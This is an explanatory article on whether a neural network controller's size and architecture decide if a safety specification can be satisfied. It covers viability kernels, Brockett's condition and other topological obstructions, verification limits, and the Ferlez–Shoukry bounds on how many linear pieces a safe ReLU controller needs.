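# Does model capacity determine whether a safety specification can be satisfied?

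## What does it mean for a model to be able to satisfy a safety specification?

A safety specification states precisely what a system must always or never do, over a stated set of inputs or starting states. For example, "the car never comes within two metres of the car in front" is a safety specification once it states the speeds and starting distances it covers. Engineers increasingly use neural networks for such tasks. These are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training. Engineers need to know whether the trained network meets its specification, but a more basic question is whether any setting of the weights would meet it. A network with too few neurons, or wrongly arranged ones, may have no such setting, in which case more data and longer training will not help.

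Researchers study this question in control theory, approximation theory (which studies the functions a network can compute or come close to) and formal verification (which proves properties of a system mathematically). These fields use different vocabularies, so the terms need some care.

### Two kinds of specification

The simpler kind of specification concerns a network on its own. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of proof methods, gives the general form as a requirement that every input in some set X produce an output in some set Y. For example, X could contain every image that differs only slightly from one photograph of a stop sign, and Y every output that ranks "stop sign" first. The specification then requires robustness, meaning that no small disturbance changes the classification. Developers usually test a network on a large collection of inputs, but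 this cannot cover all of X as the specification does, because the number of possible inputs is effectively infinite.

Many things people want from a network are hard to formalise. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, says that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to formalise, and so is a rule that a loan decision must not depend on the applicant's gender.

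The other kind of specification concerns a network that steers something, so that each output affects the next input. Researchers call this the closed loop, and the network in isolation the open loop. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the correct classification of noisy images as an open-loop example, and a car that must keep a safe distance for some period as a closed-loop one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one time step as

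x_next = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the state, such as positions and speeds, F describes how the system moves by itself, u(x) is the network's output, B describes how that output acts on the system, ε is a disturbance and δ is the length of the step. The "avoid" property requires the state to stay outside an unsafe set at every step up to a fixed horizon, from every permitted starting state and under every permitted disturbance. A small error in u at one step changes the network's input at the next step, so the state can drift into the unsafe set even if the controller's error is small at each step.

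### Controllers, architectures and capacity

A controller, or policy, is a function from what a system observes to what it does. A lookup table, a formula or a neural network can compute one. In a neural network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Bollig's notes include a network that uses three such neurons to compute the larger of two numbers, as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂). With other weights, the same three neurons compute a function with no obvious description.

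Those two networks share an architecture, which is the number of layers, the width of each (its number of neurons) and the connections between them. When asking whether a network with some property exists, it helps to think of an architecture as the set of all functions it can compute with some choice of weights. Capacity is the size of that set. Parameter count, width, depth, numerical precision and memory all affect capacity, though one is often a poor substitute for another.

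A specification is satisfiable for a class of models when at least one model in the class meets it. Other work uses the word differently. A logician such as Bollig calls a formula satisfiable when some choice of values for its variables makes it true. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on uses files that describe violations, so "unsatisfiable" there means that no violation exists and the property holds.

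### Why a yes-or-no requirement is different

Machine learning developers usually take the architecture as given and train the network to get the best score they can. A network that is too small will be less accurate, which the developer may accept. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, point out that safety specifications are often binary: "either a controller makes the system safe or it doesn't." A developer with a given architecture therefore has to ask whether any choice of weights and biases satisfies the specification at all, a question that doesn't arise when the only goal is to lower average error.

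Let f_θ be the function that an architecture computes with weights θ. Training looks for a θ with low average error over examples, and some θ will always do well relative to others. The architecture can satisfy the specification only if there is a θ for which f_θ(x) lies in the allowed set Y for every input x in X, and there may be no such θ.

When a project fails to deliver a network that provably meets its specification, the trouble may lie in any of four places:

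1. Does any function meet the specification?
2. Does any function in this architecture meet it?
3. Does training find one?
4. Can a verifier prove that the trained network meets it?

A "no" to one question forces a "no" to all the later ones. A "yes" carries no such guarantee.

Whether any function can satisfy a safety specification depends on the task and its physics, not on the network. *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) studies this for systems that must reach a target while staying in a safe region, where the question is whether every starting state has a permitted sequence of control inputs that achieves this. Researchers who construct reactive programs automatically from specifications call this property realizability. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) defines it, for one common specification language, as the existence of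 a finite-state machine that satisfies the specification in all possible executions. Ferlez and Shoukry have to assume that a suitable controller exists before they can draw conclusions about networks. For some nonlinear systems, no continuous controller works, so no ReLU network works either, because every ReLU network is continuous.

A specification that can be satisfied in principle may be impossible to satisfy under a size limit. According to *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), some short specifications have only very large implementations. The paper addresses this with bounded synthesis, which looks for an implementation with at most a set number of states and raises the limit until it finds one. For neural controllers, Ferlez and Shoukry derive a size that is sufficient under their assumptions.

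Training can fail to find weights that satisfy a specification even when such weights exist. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write network weights directly from plain-language descriptions, with no data and no training. One resulting network, with 31,298 parameters, checks the Luhn checksum, the rule that catches mistyped card numbers. They proved it correct on all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit strings in about a tenth of a second of computing. Gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error, failed on the same architecture, so the architecture was not the obstacle. They also proved that, across the family of such checksums, the gradient carries exponentially little information about which checksum is the target, which is consistent with this failure. Most safety limits demand less than being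 correct on every string.

In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) searched for quadrotor controllers that keep position, speed and tilt within set limits. They tried networks of five sizes, with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 2 to 32 neurons each. A controller passed if a statistical test showed, with 99% confidence, at most a 1% chance of a scenario in which it broke a limit or fell short of the stated performance. Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from a reward, produced no passing controller at any size, although its controllers only had to pass the safety part of the test. An evolution strategy, which perturbs the weights at random and moves towards the perturbations that do better, produced passing controllers at the three largest sizes with 50 control updates a second and at the four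 largest with 100.

Most of these networks were large enough, though someone who had tried only reinforcement learning might well have concluded that all of them were too small. The evolution strategy succeeded with the 2×2 network once the researchers added a fixed linear controller to the network's output, but the controller changes the set of available functions, so it is still unknown whether the 2×2 network could succeed without it.

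A verifier can't always prove whether a model satisfies a specification. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" result is not evidence of danger, because the verifier may have run out of time.

### A brake that a chain of neurons cannot work

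In a toy example, a cart runs along a track, and x is its position in metres from the middle of a crossing. The brake is on when the controller's output is above 0 and off when it is below 0. The specification requires the brake to be on whenever |x| is at most 0.5 and off whenever |x| is at least 1.5. At distances in between, the brake may be on or off.

Many functions of x meet this. If the sensor's readings could be wrong by half a metre, none would, because the positions 0.5 and 1.5 could both produce the reading 1.0, and no function can output both "on" and "off" for the same reading.

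Now take a ReLU network of width 1, with one neuron per layer and as many layers as one likes. Each layer turns its single input z into max(0, wz + b). As z grows, this either never decreases or never increases. A chain of such steps has the same property, which mathematicians call being monotone. But the specification needs an output below 0 at x = −1.5, above 0 at x = 0 and below 0 again at x = 1.5. No monotone function rises and then falls, so no choice of weights works at any depth. (This is the simplest instance of a theorem that Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove for networks no wider than their number of inputs.)

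One hidden layer with two ReLU neurons is enough to satisfy the specification, since it can compute 1 − |x| using |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). This output is at least 0.5 wherever the brake must be on and at most −0.5 wherever it must be off. The controller therefore has a margin of 0.5, and output errors smaller than that do not violate the specification. This network has 7 parameters, while a width-1 chain with a hundred hidden layers has 202 and cannot satisfy the specification, so parameter count alone does not determine whether a network can satisfy it.

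An average score would hide the chain's failure. Suppose a tester samples positions uniformly between −10 and 10 metres and ignores the stretches where either answer is acceptable. That leaves 18 metres of track, and the brake must be on for one of them. A width-1 network that never brakes is right on 17 of the 18 metres, or about 94%, and no width-1 network does better. But a cart controlled by this network would drive straight through the crossing.

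The two-neuron network can fail in the same way as the width-1 network, but for a different reason. If its starting weights make both neurons output 0 at every position in the training data, the gradient for those neurons is zero, and only the constant at the output can change. Training then produces a constant function, which will be negative because so few of the examples call for braking. Retraining from new random weights could fix this, but it wouldn't help the width-1 network.

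A verifier can fail to prove that the network is safe even with the good weights. Interval analysis, a very fast method, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron separately. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, it bounds each of the two neurons between 0 and 0.5, and therefore the output 1 − |x| between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0.5, but the method doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never positive at the same time. The proof fails because a lower bound of 0 does not establish that the output is above 0. Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this, since the lower bound on each half is 0.5. Replacing the network with 1.2 − |x|, which also meets the specification, works too and gives a lower bound of 0.2 without splitting. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) gives an example of two networks that compute exactly the same function, only one of which passes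 interval analysis.

### What a larger architecture guarantees

Going from one neuron per layer to two made the brake specification satisfiable. Enlarging an architecture cannot make a satisfiable specification unsatisfiable, provided that the larger architecture contains every function of the smaller one, because any function that met the specification is still available. We call this the monotonicity principle (the name refers to size, not to the monotone functions above). Equivalently, if a large architecture cannot meet a specification, neither can any architecture it contains.

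A larger network can easily be built to compute the same function as a smaller one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle*, widen a network without changing its output by adding a neuron that contributes nothing or splitting an existing neuron in two. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, deepen a network by copying its layers and adding new ones that pass their input along unchanged.

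But a network with more parameters does not necessarily contain the smaller one. The hundred-layer chain has almost thirty times as many parameters as the two-neuron network and does not contain it. The specification must also concern only the function the network computes, which rules out deadlines. On the microcontroller that Cao and colleagues used, their smallest plain quadrotor network took about 19 microseconds per decision and their largest about 256. The small network would meet a time limit between those two times, and the large one would not.

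The principle doesn't settle whether training will find weights that satisfy the specification, or whether anyone can prove that they do. Kaiming He and colleagues trained image classifiers with 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one had higher training error throughout, even though its architecture contains the shallower one. Its error on validation images was 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for the shallower network. When they added shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it, the 34-layer network's validation error fell to 25.0% with no extra parameters. Cao and colleagues found a related effect among the quadrotor controllers that passed their check, where larger networks tended to have smaller verified regions of safe operation. They attributed this to the evolution strategy's difficulty in estimating gradients when there are many weights.

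If a small network has already been proved safe, a padded copy of it is easy to prove safe too, because the idle neurons contribute nothing. But training may instead return any other network in the larger set, which the verifier would then have to check from scratch.

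## When can no controller of any size satisfy the specification?

Enlarging an architecture lets it compute more functions, but this doesn't help if no function meets the specification. The system may be physically unable to avoid failure. The task may need a discontinuous controller, while standard networks compute only continuous functions. The sensors may not provide the information needed to choose the right action, or the requirements may contradict one another.

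### When failure is already unavoidable

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. It cannot steer, and its brakes slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the controller brakes fully from the first instant, the car hits the obstacle after two seconds at 10 m/s, the lowest impact speed any controller can achieve. No controller can satisfy the specification "never reach the obstacle" from this starting state, whether it is a network of any size, a lookup table or a human driver.

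At 30 metres the car has not failed yet, but it can no longer avoid failing. In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time. It is therefore the largest safe set, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) puts it. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) attributes the concept to Aubin's work of 1991. For the car, the kernel is every state with d ≥ v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed (counting a stop right at the obstacle as safe).

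A policy is safe only if each of its actions keeps the system inside the kernel. According to *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), any other action leads to failure in finite time. A controller that sees the full state and can compute any function of it can therefore satisfy an avoidance specification exactly when every permitted starting state, however rare, lies in the kernel.

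Restricting the starting states can make the specification satisfiable. If the car is never faster than √300 ≈ 17.3 m/s when the obstacle is 30 metres away, a controller that always brakes fully meets the specification. A network can compute this constant function with every weight at zero and the right output bias, so lowering the permitted speed by less than 3 m/s is enough to remove the need for any hidden neurons in a task that was impossible for every network. Better brakes would also work, since at 7 m/s² the car stops from 20 m/s in under 29 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it would need 50 metres.

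### When the controller would have to jump

A standard feedforward network is a chain of weighted sums and continuous functions, so its output is continuous, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. If the controller is also memoryless, meaning that its output depends only on the current input, it cannot perform some tasks even when every starting state lies in the kernel.

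The simplest case is a point that moves round a circle and has to settle at a goal from every starting position. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) uses it as a test problem. The controller sets the point's velocity, u, which must be negative just to one side of the goal and positive just to the other, so that the point moves towards the goal from both. If u varies continuously with position, it must be zero somewhere on the long way round between those two sides, and a point that starts there never moves. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) explains that, for the same reason, no continuous feedback can bring a pendulum upright from every position, though feedback with a single jump can.

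An obstacle in the plane has the same effect. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example of a dog trying to reach a cat sitting still behind an obstacle. The dog should pass on the left from some positions and on the right from others, so its decision has to jump somewhere between them. The set of starting points from which a system settles at a stable goal is called the domain of attraction. Milnor's theorem implies that under continuous feedback this set can always be stretched smoothly into the whole of ordinary space, so it has no holes. The free space around an obstacle has a hole, so no continuous memoryless controller can steer the system around the obstacle to one stable goal from every free starting position. Adding neurons can make the change from "left" to "right" steeper, but the change remains continuous.

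A robot that stands still never hits the obstacle, so the difficulty arises when the robot must also reach the goal or cannot stop. If a vehicle cannot stop and its controller is continuous, the place where it passes the obstacle depends continuously on where it started. If vehicles starting on the far left can only pass on the left, and those starting on the far right can only pass on the right, some vehicle starting in between must crash.

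*Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) gives an example with no goal to reach. A point in the plane must stay in the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Its velocity is x + u, where x is its position and u is a push whose length is always exactly 1, like that of a thruster without a throttle. A push towards the centre keeps the point in the disc from any position, and at the edge no other push works. But no continuous function can assign a push of length 1 to every point of the disc so that the pushes all round the edge point straight inwards. Always pushing towards the centre, for example, is discontinuous at the centre, because pushes on opposite sides of it point in opposite directions.

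### Brockett's condition

Continuity can fail even in empty space with nothing to avoid. In 1983 Roger Brockett considered a system with three coordinates and two controls, u and v:

ẋ = u,  ẏ = v,  ż = yu − xv

The dots denote rates of change. A controller can move this system from any point to any other. For instance, moving x and y anticlockwise around a square of side 1, starting and ending at the origin, lowers z by 2 and returns x and y to their starting values. But no continuous memoryless feedback that a ReLU network could compute makes the system settle at the origin.

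Brockett's condition explains why. The system can be written as ṡ = f(s, u), where s is the state and u now stands for all the controls. If continuous feedback can make a point stable and attracting, then f must produce every sufficiently small velocity from some state and control. Brockett's example cannot produce the velocity (0, 0, ε) for any nonzero ε, however small, because the first two entries force both controls to be zero, which makes the third entry zero too. So no continuous feedback can make the point stable and attracting.

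Sontag sketches the proof. If a feedback stabilises the system, there is a region around the goal where every velocity on the boundary points inwards. Subtracting a small constant velocity p everywhere leaves the boundary velocities pointing inwards. A continuous velocity field that points inwards all along the boundary must be zero somewhere inside the region, and at that point the original velocity was p. Since p can be any small velocity, the system must be able to produce every small velocity.

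Brockett's theorem also applies to ReLU networks when the system itself is reasonably smooth. Brockett stated it for differentiable feedback, and ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere, but Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021) point out in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* that the proof needs only a continuous closed loop with one possible path from each starting state. ReLU networks meet this condition for such systems because their slopes are bounded.

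Sontag's example is a shopping cart, which cannot roll sideways but can reach any position by turning and rolling. Brockett's condition is necessary for continuous stabilising feedback but not sufficient, as Sontag also describes a system that meets the condition and has no such feedback. *On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability* (2026) discusses Coron's stronger test but notes that Brockett's is arguably easier to use.

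### Ways round the obstruction, and what they cost

A controller with discrete outputs can jump from "left" to "right", but noise near the dividing line may then make it switch back and forth repeatedly, which control engineers call chattering. De Priester and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to drive a vehicle past an obstacle by choosing among five steering values. The network steered left from one side of the centre line and right from the other. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the measured position, a vehicle that started on the centre line drove into the obstacle. Sontag describes one remedy, which is to hold each decision for a minimum time so that the system gets clear of the line before the controller measures again. Holding it for too long makes the system unstable.

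Another remedy is one bit of memory. De Priester and colleagues split the circle into a clockwise region and an anticlockwise region that overlap by about 0.8 radians on the far side from the goal. The controller stores its current direction and changes it only on leaving the region for that direction. As long as the overlap is wider than the noise, the controller cannot keep switching back and forth, and the method fixed both the circle and the obstacle problem in their simulations. In *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021), Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas use a controller that switches in a similar way between heading for the target and sliding round an obstacle. They prove safety and convergence from every free starting point, for any number of separate ellipsoidal obstacles in two or more dimensions. Such switching controllers are harder to analyse, and *Data-Assisted Vision-Based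 Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) calls robustness guarantees for them "far from trivial". A plain feedforward network also cannot store the bit, so the engineer has to supply it from outside or choose an architecture with memory.

Brockett's system can be stabilised if the feedback depends on time as well as state. *Exponential Stabilization of Nonholonomic Systems by means of Oscillating Controls* (2015) constructs feedback of this kind that works from every starting point. The controls have to keep oscillating, much as a driver moves a car back and forth to get into a tight parking space.

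Deliberately adding random noise can help too. Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, combines smooth feedback with noise that is strong far from the goal and fades to zero at it, and proves that the system reaches the goal with probability 1. But this guarantee doesn't bound the time needed, and the system may stay trapped near a non-convex obstacle for a long time. The proof also assumes that the walls reflect the system back into the free space, so it takes for granted the collision avoidance that a safety specification would require.

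The remaining option is to weaken the specification. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) notes that continuous feedback can achieve convergence from almost every starting point, while switching achieves it from all of them. The exceptions have zero probability under a random start, but Berkane and colleagues point out that, under continuous feedback, arbitrarily small disturbances can make the system settle somewhere other than the target. Whether the weaker specification is acceptable depends on whether a stuck system can wait for help, as a warehouse robot can but an aircraft can't.

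### When the sensors leave out something that matters

Suppose the car 30 metres from the obstacle has only a distance sensor, and the specification also forbids full braking whenever half braking would stop the car in time, because passengers may be standing. At 17.3 m/s, the car is on the edge of the viability kernel, and full braking is the only safe action. At 5 m/s, half braking stops the car within 5 metres, so full braking is forbidden. The sensor reads 30 metres in both cases, so no controller that chooses how hard to brake from that reading alone can satisfy the specification at both speeds, whatever its size.

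A memoryless controller can satisfy the specification only if, for each possible reading, at least one action is acceptable in every state that could have produced that reading. It is not enough for each pair of these states to share an acceptable action. For example, if one state permits going left or straight, another straight or right, and a third left or right, then each pair shares an action, but no action is acceptable in all three.

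Memory can sometimes supply what a sensor leaves out. For example, a controller can calculate speed from two successive distance readings. But the second reading comes too late for the car on the edge of the kernel, which has no distance to spare and travels another 1.7 metres in the tenth of a second between readings.

The noisy vehicle of de Priester and colleagues is a different problem, although it looks similar. Near the centre line, the vehicle could get past the obstacle on either side, provided that it kept to one. A better position sensor would only have narrowed the band in which it kept switching between sides.

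### When the requirements contradict each other

Some contradictions in a specification are easy to see. Berkane and colleagues, for example, have to assume that the target is not inside an obstacle. Other contradictions only appear in the arithmetic. Suppose a car must cruise at 20 m/s, must never brake harder than 3 m/s², and must stop for any obstacle its sensor detects at 60 metres. It needs at least 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 67 metres to stop, so no controller can meet all three requirements. Dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, and so does lowering the speed to 18.9 m/s.

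Kvalheim and Koditschek describe a contradiction that arithmetic alone would not uncover. A wheeled robot filming an experiment must keep its camera within 90 degrees of the experiment, stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from it, and avoid one or more obstacles. To make the robot's behaviour smooth and predictable, the controller must also be a continuous function of position and heading. They prove that no such controller can keep the robot safe, in the strict sense that a robot at the edge of the permitted set must move immediately back into its interior.

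Their proof extends Brockett's argument from points to regions. It uses the Euler characteristic, which for a flat connected region equals 1 minus the number of holes. Unless this number is 0, a continuous velocity field that points inwards all round the boundary must be zero somewhere. The ring around the experiment has one hole and each of the n obstacles adds another, so its Euler characteristic is −n. With no obstacles, this is 0 and the test does not rule out a controller. With one or more, the robot would again have to be able to produce every small velocity, which is impossible because it cannot move sideways. If a developer added one obstacle to a working simulation and training then failed, they could easily blame the size of the network by mistake.

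### Telling these cases from a network that is too small

An engineer who suspects that physics makes the specification impossible to satisfy can compute the kernel without using a network. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives a procedure for systems with finitely many states and actions. The procedure starts with every state that has not failed, deletes those from which every action leads to failure or to a deleted state, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes.

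For example, suppose a car moves along a road divided into cells. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. If the car is one cell from an obstacle at speed 2, it hits the obstacle even if it slows to 1, so the first pass deletes that state. If it is three cells away at speed 3, it can avoid a collision on this step only by slowing to 2, which leaves it one cell away at speed 2. The second pass deletes this state because its only safe move leads to the state already deleted.

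If the procedure deletes a required starting state at any pass, no controller can satisfy the specification. For a continuous system, the grid introduces errors, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that ordinary grid methods may classify unsafe states as safe. It offers a method that can only err by classifying safe states as unsafe, which makes it suitable for showing that a state is safe. Proving that no controller exists requires a method that errs in the other direction, by computing a set guaranteed to contain the whole kernel.

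If the required starting states remain after the procedure, it also produces a controller, which is a table that lists a safe action for each state. If no such table exists, the engineer can relax the requirements one at a time to find which ones conflict. If a table works with the full state but none works with the sensor readings alone, the readings lack information the controller needs.

A table's output can also change abruptly between neighboring states, which a network's cannot. *Obstructions to asymptotic stabilization* (2022) observes that tests such as Brockett's save the effort of searching for feedback laws that do not exist. Simulation may also show signs that no such law exists, with the failing starting states shrinking to a thin band around a dividing line as the networks get larger, but never disappearing.

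The best evidence that size is the problem is a controller already known to work, such as a hand-written formula. Its output must be a continuous function of the sensor readings, and it must still work when that output is slightly wrong. In *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020) use a limit on how steeply such a controller's output can change, together with the system's tolerance for error, to calculate a network size that is sure to be enough.

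## How large must a network be to contain a safe controller?

Suppose that a safe controller exists and that its output depends continuously on the sensor readings. Without knowing what the controller is, Ferlez and Shoukry give a number of neurons that is enough for some setting of a network's weights to do the same job.

### From a margin to a size

In the brake example, the controller 1 − |x| has a margin of 0.5, so a network is large enough if its output can stay less than 0.5 away from 1 − |x| everywhere on the track.

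When a controller steers a system, its errors also move the state, so a margin in the output is not enough. Starting from the same state, the network and the safe controller will bring the system to slightly different places after a short time. The network is still safe if the specification tolerates a difference of that size. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Assume that some controller meets the specification even when the state is off by up to δ.
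2. Calculate the largest control error, μ, that keeps the difference in state below δ.
3. Count how many linear pieces a function needs to come within μ of any controller whose output is no steeper than a known limit.
4. Choose an architecture that can compute every continuous function with that many pieces.

Steps 3 and 4 cover every controller that could be the safe one, so nobody has to find it first.

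### The theorem of Ferlez and Shoukry

The theorem concerns a system whose state has n coordinates and lies in a bounded set X. The distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate. There are three main assumptions:

- The system's velocity changes by at most K_x per unit of change in the state and by at most K_u per unit of change in the control.
- Some controller whose Lipschitz constant, or greatest steepness, is at most K_cont meets the specification with margin δ. That is, the specification still holds if something shifts the state by up to δ at the end of every period of τ seconds.
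- This controller keeps the state in X. If the state starts within δ of the edge, the controller brings it at least δ away from the edge within τ seconds.

Let e be the distance between the state under the network and the state under the safe controller. It grows at a rate of at most (K_x + K_u·K)·e + K_u·μ, where K is the network's own Lipschitz constant. The first term arises because the two systems are in different states, and the second because the network's output is slightly wrong. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result on quantities that grow in this way, limits e after τ seconds to K_u·μ·τ·exp((K_x + K_u·K)τ). With K set to 2K_cont, this gives the theorem's condition on μ:

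K_u·μ·τ·exp((K_x + 2K_u·K_cont)τ) < δ

The differences do not build up across periods because each period starts a new comparison from the state the network has reached, and the margin allows for a new shift every time. The guarantee covers only the state at the end of each period, so the specification needs some room for movement in between.

To count the pieces, Ferlez and Shoukry lay a grid over X with a step η of at most μ/(3K_cont). At the grid points, the approximating function copies the safe controller's output. Elsewhere, its value lies between values copied from grid points at most 2η away, where the safe controller's output differs by at most 2η·K_cont, or two thirds of μ. They then cut each grid cube into n! simplexes, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. The values at a simplex's n + 1 corners determine one linear function, so the number of pieces is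 at most the number of simplexes. An architecture is large enough if its number of pieces N satisfies

N ≥ n!·⌈ext(X)/η + 2⌉^n

where ext(X) is the side of the smallest cube that contains X, and the brackets mean rounding up. The added 2 allows for cubes that stick out over the edge.

The architecture is a "two-level lattice" network. It computes N linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest minimum. The number of neurons differs from N but grows only polynomially with it. A controller with several outputs needs one such network per output.

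### What the formula gives

Suppose K_x = K_u = K_cont = 1, τ = 0.1 and ext(X) = 2, with two state variables and a margin of 0.05. The exponential is e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, so μ must be below 0.05/0.135 ≈ 0.370, and η can be about 0.123. Then 2/η + 2 ≈ 18.2, which rounds up to 19. The grid has 19 × 19 = 361 squares, each cut into two triangles, which gives 722 pieces.

The printed condition uses a bound of 2K_cont on the approximating function's Lipschitz constant, but the proof shows only that the constant is at most 3K_cont. The table gives the results with both bounds.

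| State variables | K_cont | Margin δ | Pieces, with 2K_cont | Pieces, with 3K_cont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 722 | 800 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.025 | 2,450 | 2,888 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.05 | about 1.9 million | about 14 million |
| 6 | 1 | 0.05 | about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |

For small margins, halving δ multiplies the number of pieces by about 2^n. Making the controller steeper increases the number even more, because K_cont affects both the grid step and the exponent. The dimension matters most, since going from two state variables to six increases the number of pieces from 722 to 34 billion.

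The margin δ also cannot exceed the distance the system can cover in one period, because a state on the edge of X has to travel at least δ within τ seconds. In the first row of the table, the system must be able to move away from the edge at an average of 0.5 units a second.

### Sufficient, but often far from necessary

A network of the size given by the bound is large enough, but a smaller one may also work. For example, suppose a point must stay in the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, and the controller sets its velocity directly. The controller u = −x brings a point from the edge to about 0.905 within a tenth of a second, which leaves room for shifts of 0.05. The constants used above are valid upper limits for this system, so the theorem gives 722 pieces. But u = −x is linear, so it needs only one piece per output, which four ReLU neurons can provide. The six-dimensional version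 needs twelve neurons, while the theorem gives 34 billion pieces.

Much of this excess comes from the proof method. In the 2020 version of the theorem, Ferlez and colleagues needed 20 pieces per grid cell in two dimensions and about 1.9 million in six. The later proof needs 2 pieces per cell in two dimensions and 720 in six. Ferlez and Shoukry expect that better ways of dividing the space, or architectures other than the lattice, would reduce the size further.

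The 2020 paper also applies the older formula to an inverted pendulum and gets sizes ranging from 235 pieces at a margin of 0.87 to 2,880 pieces at a margin of 0.0275. Ferlez and colleagues then trained a 400-piece network on 8,400 examples from a controller that a design tool produced. In simulation, the network met the specification from both starting states they show.

However, the pendulum does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The set X is a square in which the angle and angular velocity both range from −1 to 1. A pendulum at angle 1 that is swinging outwards leaves this square whatever the controller does. The sizes also imply a slope limit of K_cont = 0.1, but balancing a pendulum of the stated mass and length requires a control input that changes by at least 4.9 per radian. At a given μ, using 4.9 would multiply the sizes by about 2,400. The evidence that 400 pieces are enough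 therefore comes from the simulation, which covers two starting states. To get the guarantee for a system with momentum, an engineer has to choose an X that a controller can always keep the system inside, such as a suitable part of the viability kernel.

### Can a better construction avoid the exponential growth?

If we know only how steep the controller can be, no construction can avoid a network size that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Error Bounds for Approximations with Deep ReLU Networks*, Yarotsky (2017) proved that a network with about ε^(−d/r) weights, times a logarithmic factor, can approximate to within ε any function of d variables whose derivatives up to order r are bounded. For ε = 0.1 and six variables, this is a million weights for r = 1 and a thousand for r = 2, ignoring constants that can be large. Smoother functions therefore need far fewer weights,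 but the number still grows exponentially with d.

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli had already shown in *Optimal Nonlinear Approximation* (1989) that no method can improve on the rate ε^(−d/r) if its parameters depend continuously on the function it approximates. Without that condition, very deep networks can do better. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal Approximation of Continuous Functions by Very Deep ReLU Networks*, reduced the exponent from d to d/2 for functions with a limited slope, which reduces the million weights to a thousand.

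A counting argument shows why the exponent can't be smaller. Place a small bump at each of roughly ε^(−d) grid points, and let each bump point up or down independently. An architecture that can approximate every such function must produce every pattern of ups and downs. The number of points at which a ReLU network with W weights can produce every pattern grows at most as W², so W must be at least of order ε^(−d/2).

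These lower bounds apply to the worst function in a class. They don't show that a particular safety specification needs a large network, because many different controllers may satisfy it and the network only has to match one. A lower bound for a specification has to show that no smaller network can match any of the acceptable controllers. Robust classification has its own size bounds.

Extending the brake example gives such a bound. Suppose the track has 128 crossings, 4 metres apart, each with the same braking rule. Any acceptable output must change sign 256 times along the track. A linear piece changes sign at most once, so the output needs at least 256 pieces. With one input, a single hidden layer of w neurons produces at most w + 1 pieces, so the layer needs at least 255 neurons.

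A deep network needs far fewer neurons than a shallow one. Two neurons can fold a stretch of track in half, so that positions at equal distances from the middle produce the same value. Eight layers of two neurons each fold the track into 256 equal lengths, and the resulting network satisfies the specification with 16 neurons.

The number of pieces can grow this quickly with depth in higher dimensions too. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) describes Montúfar's lower bound on the largest number of pieces a ReLU network can have, which grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) uses the same bound. For a network with two inputs and ten neurons per layer, each added layer multiplies the bound by at least 25 and adds only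 110 weights and biases. But 110 numbers cannot set all the new pieces independently, so many of them must follow a common pattern. If the crossings were unevenly spaced, the weights would have to encode each position separately, and much of the saving would disappear.

### Systems built from small parts

The structure of a system can remove the exponential growth. For example, suppose a system with six state variables consists of three separate systems with two variables each. The theorem then applies to each part, so three networks of 722 pieces each are enough, for a total of 2,166 pieces. The formula for the whole system gives 34 billion.

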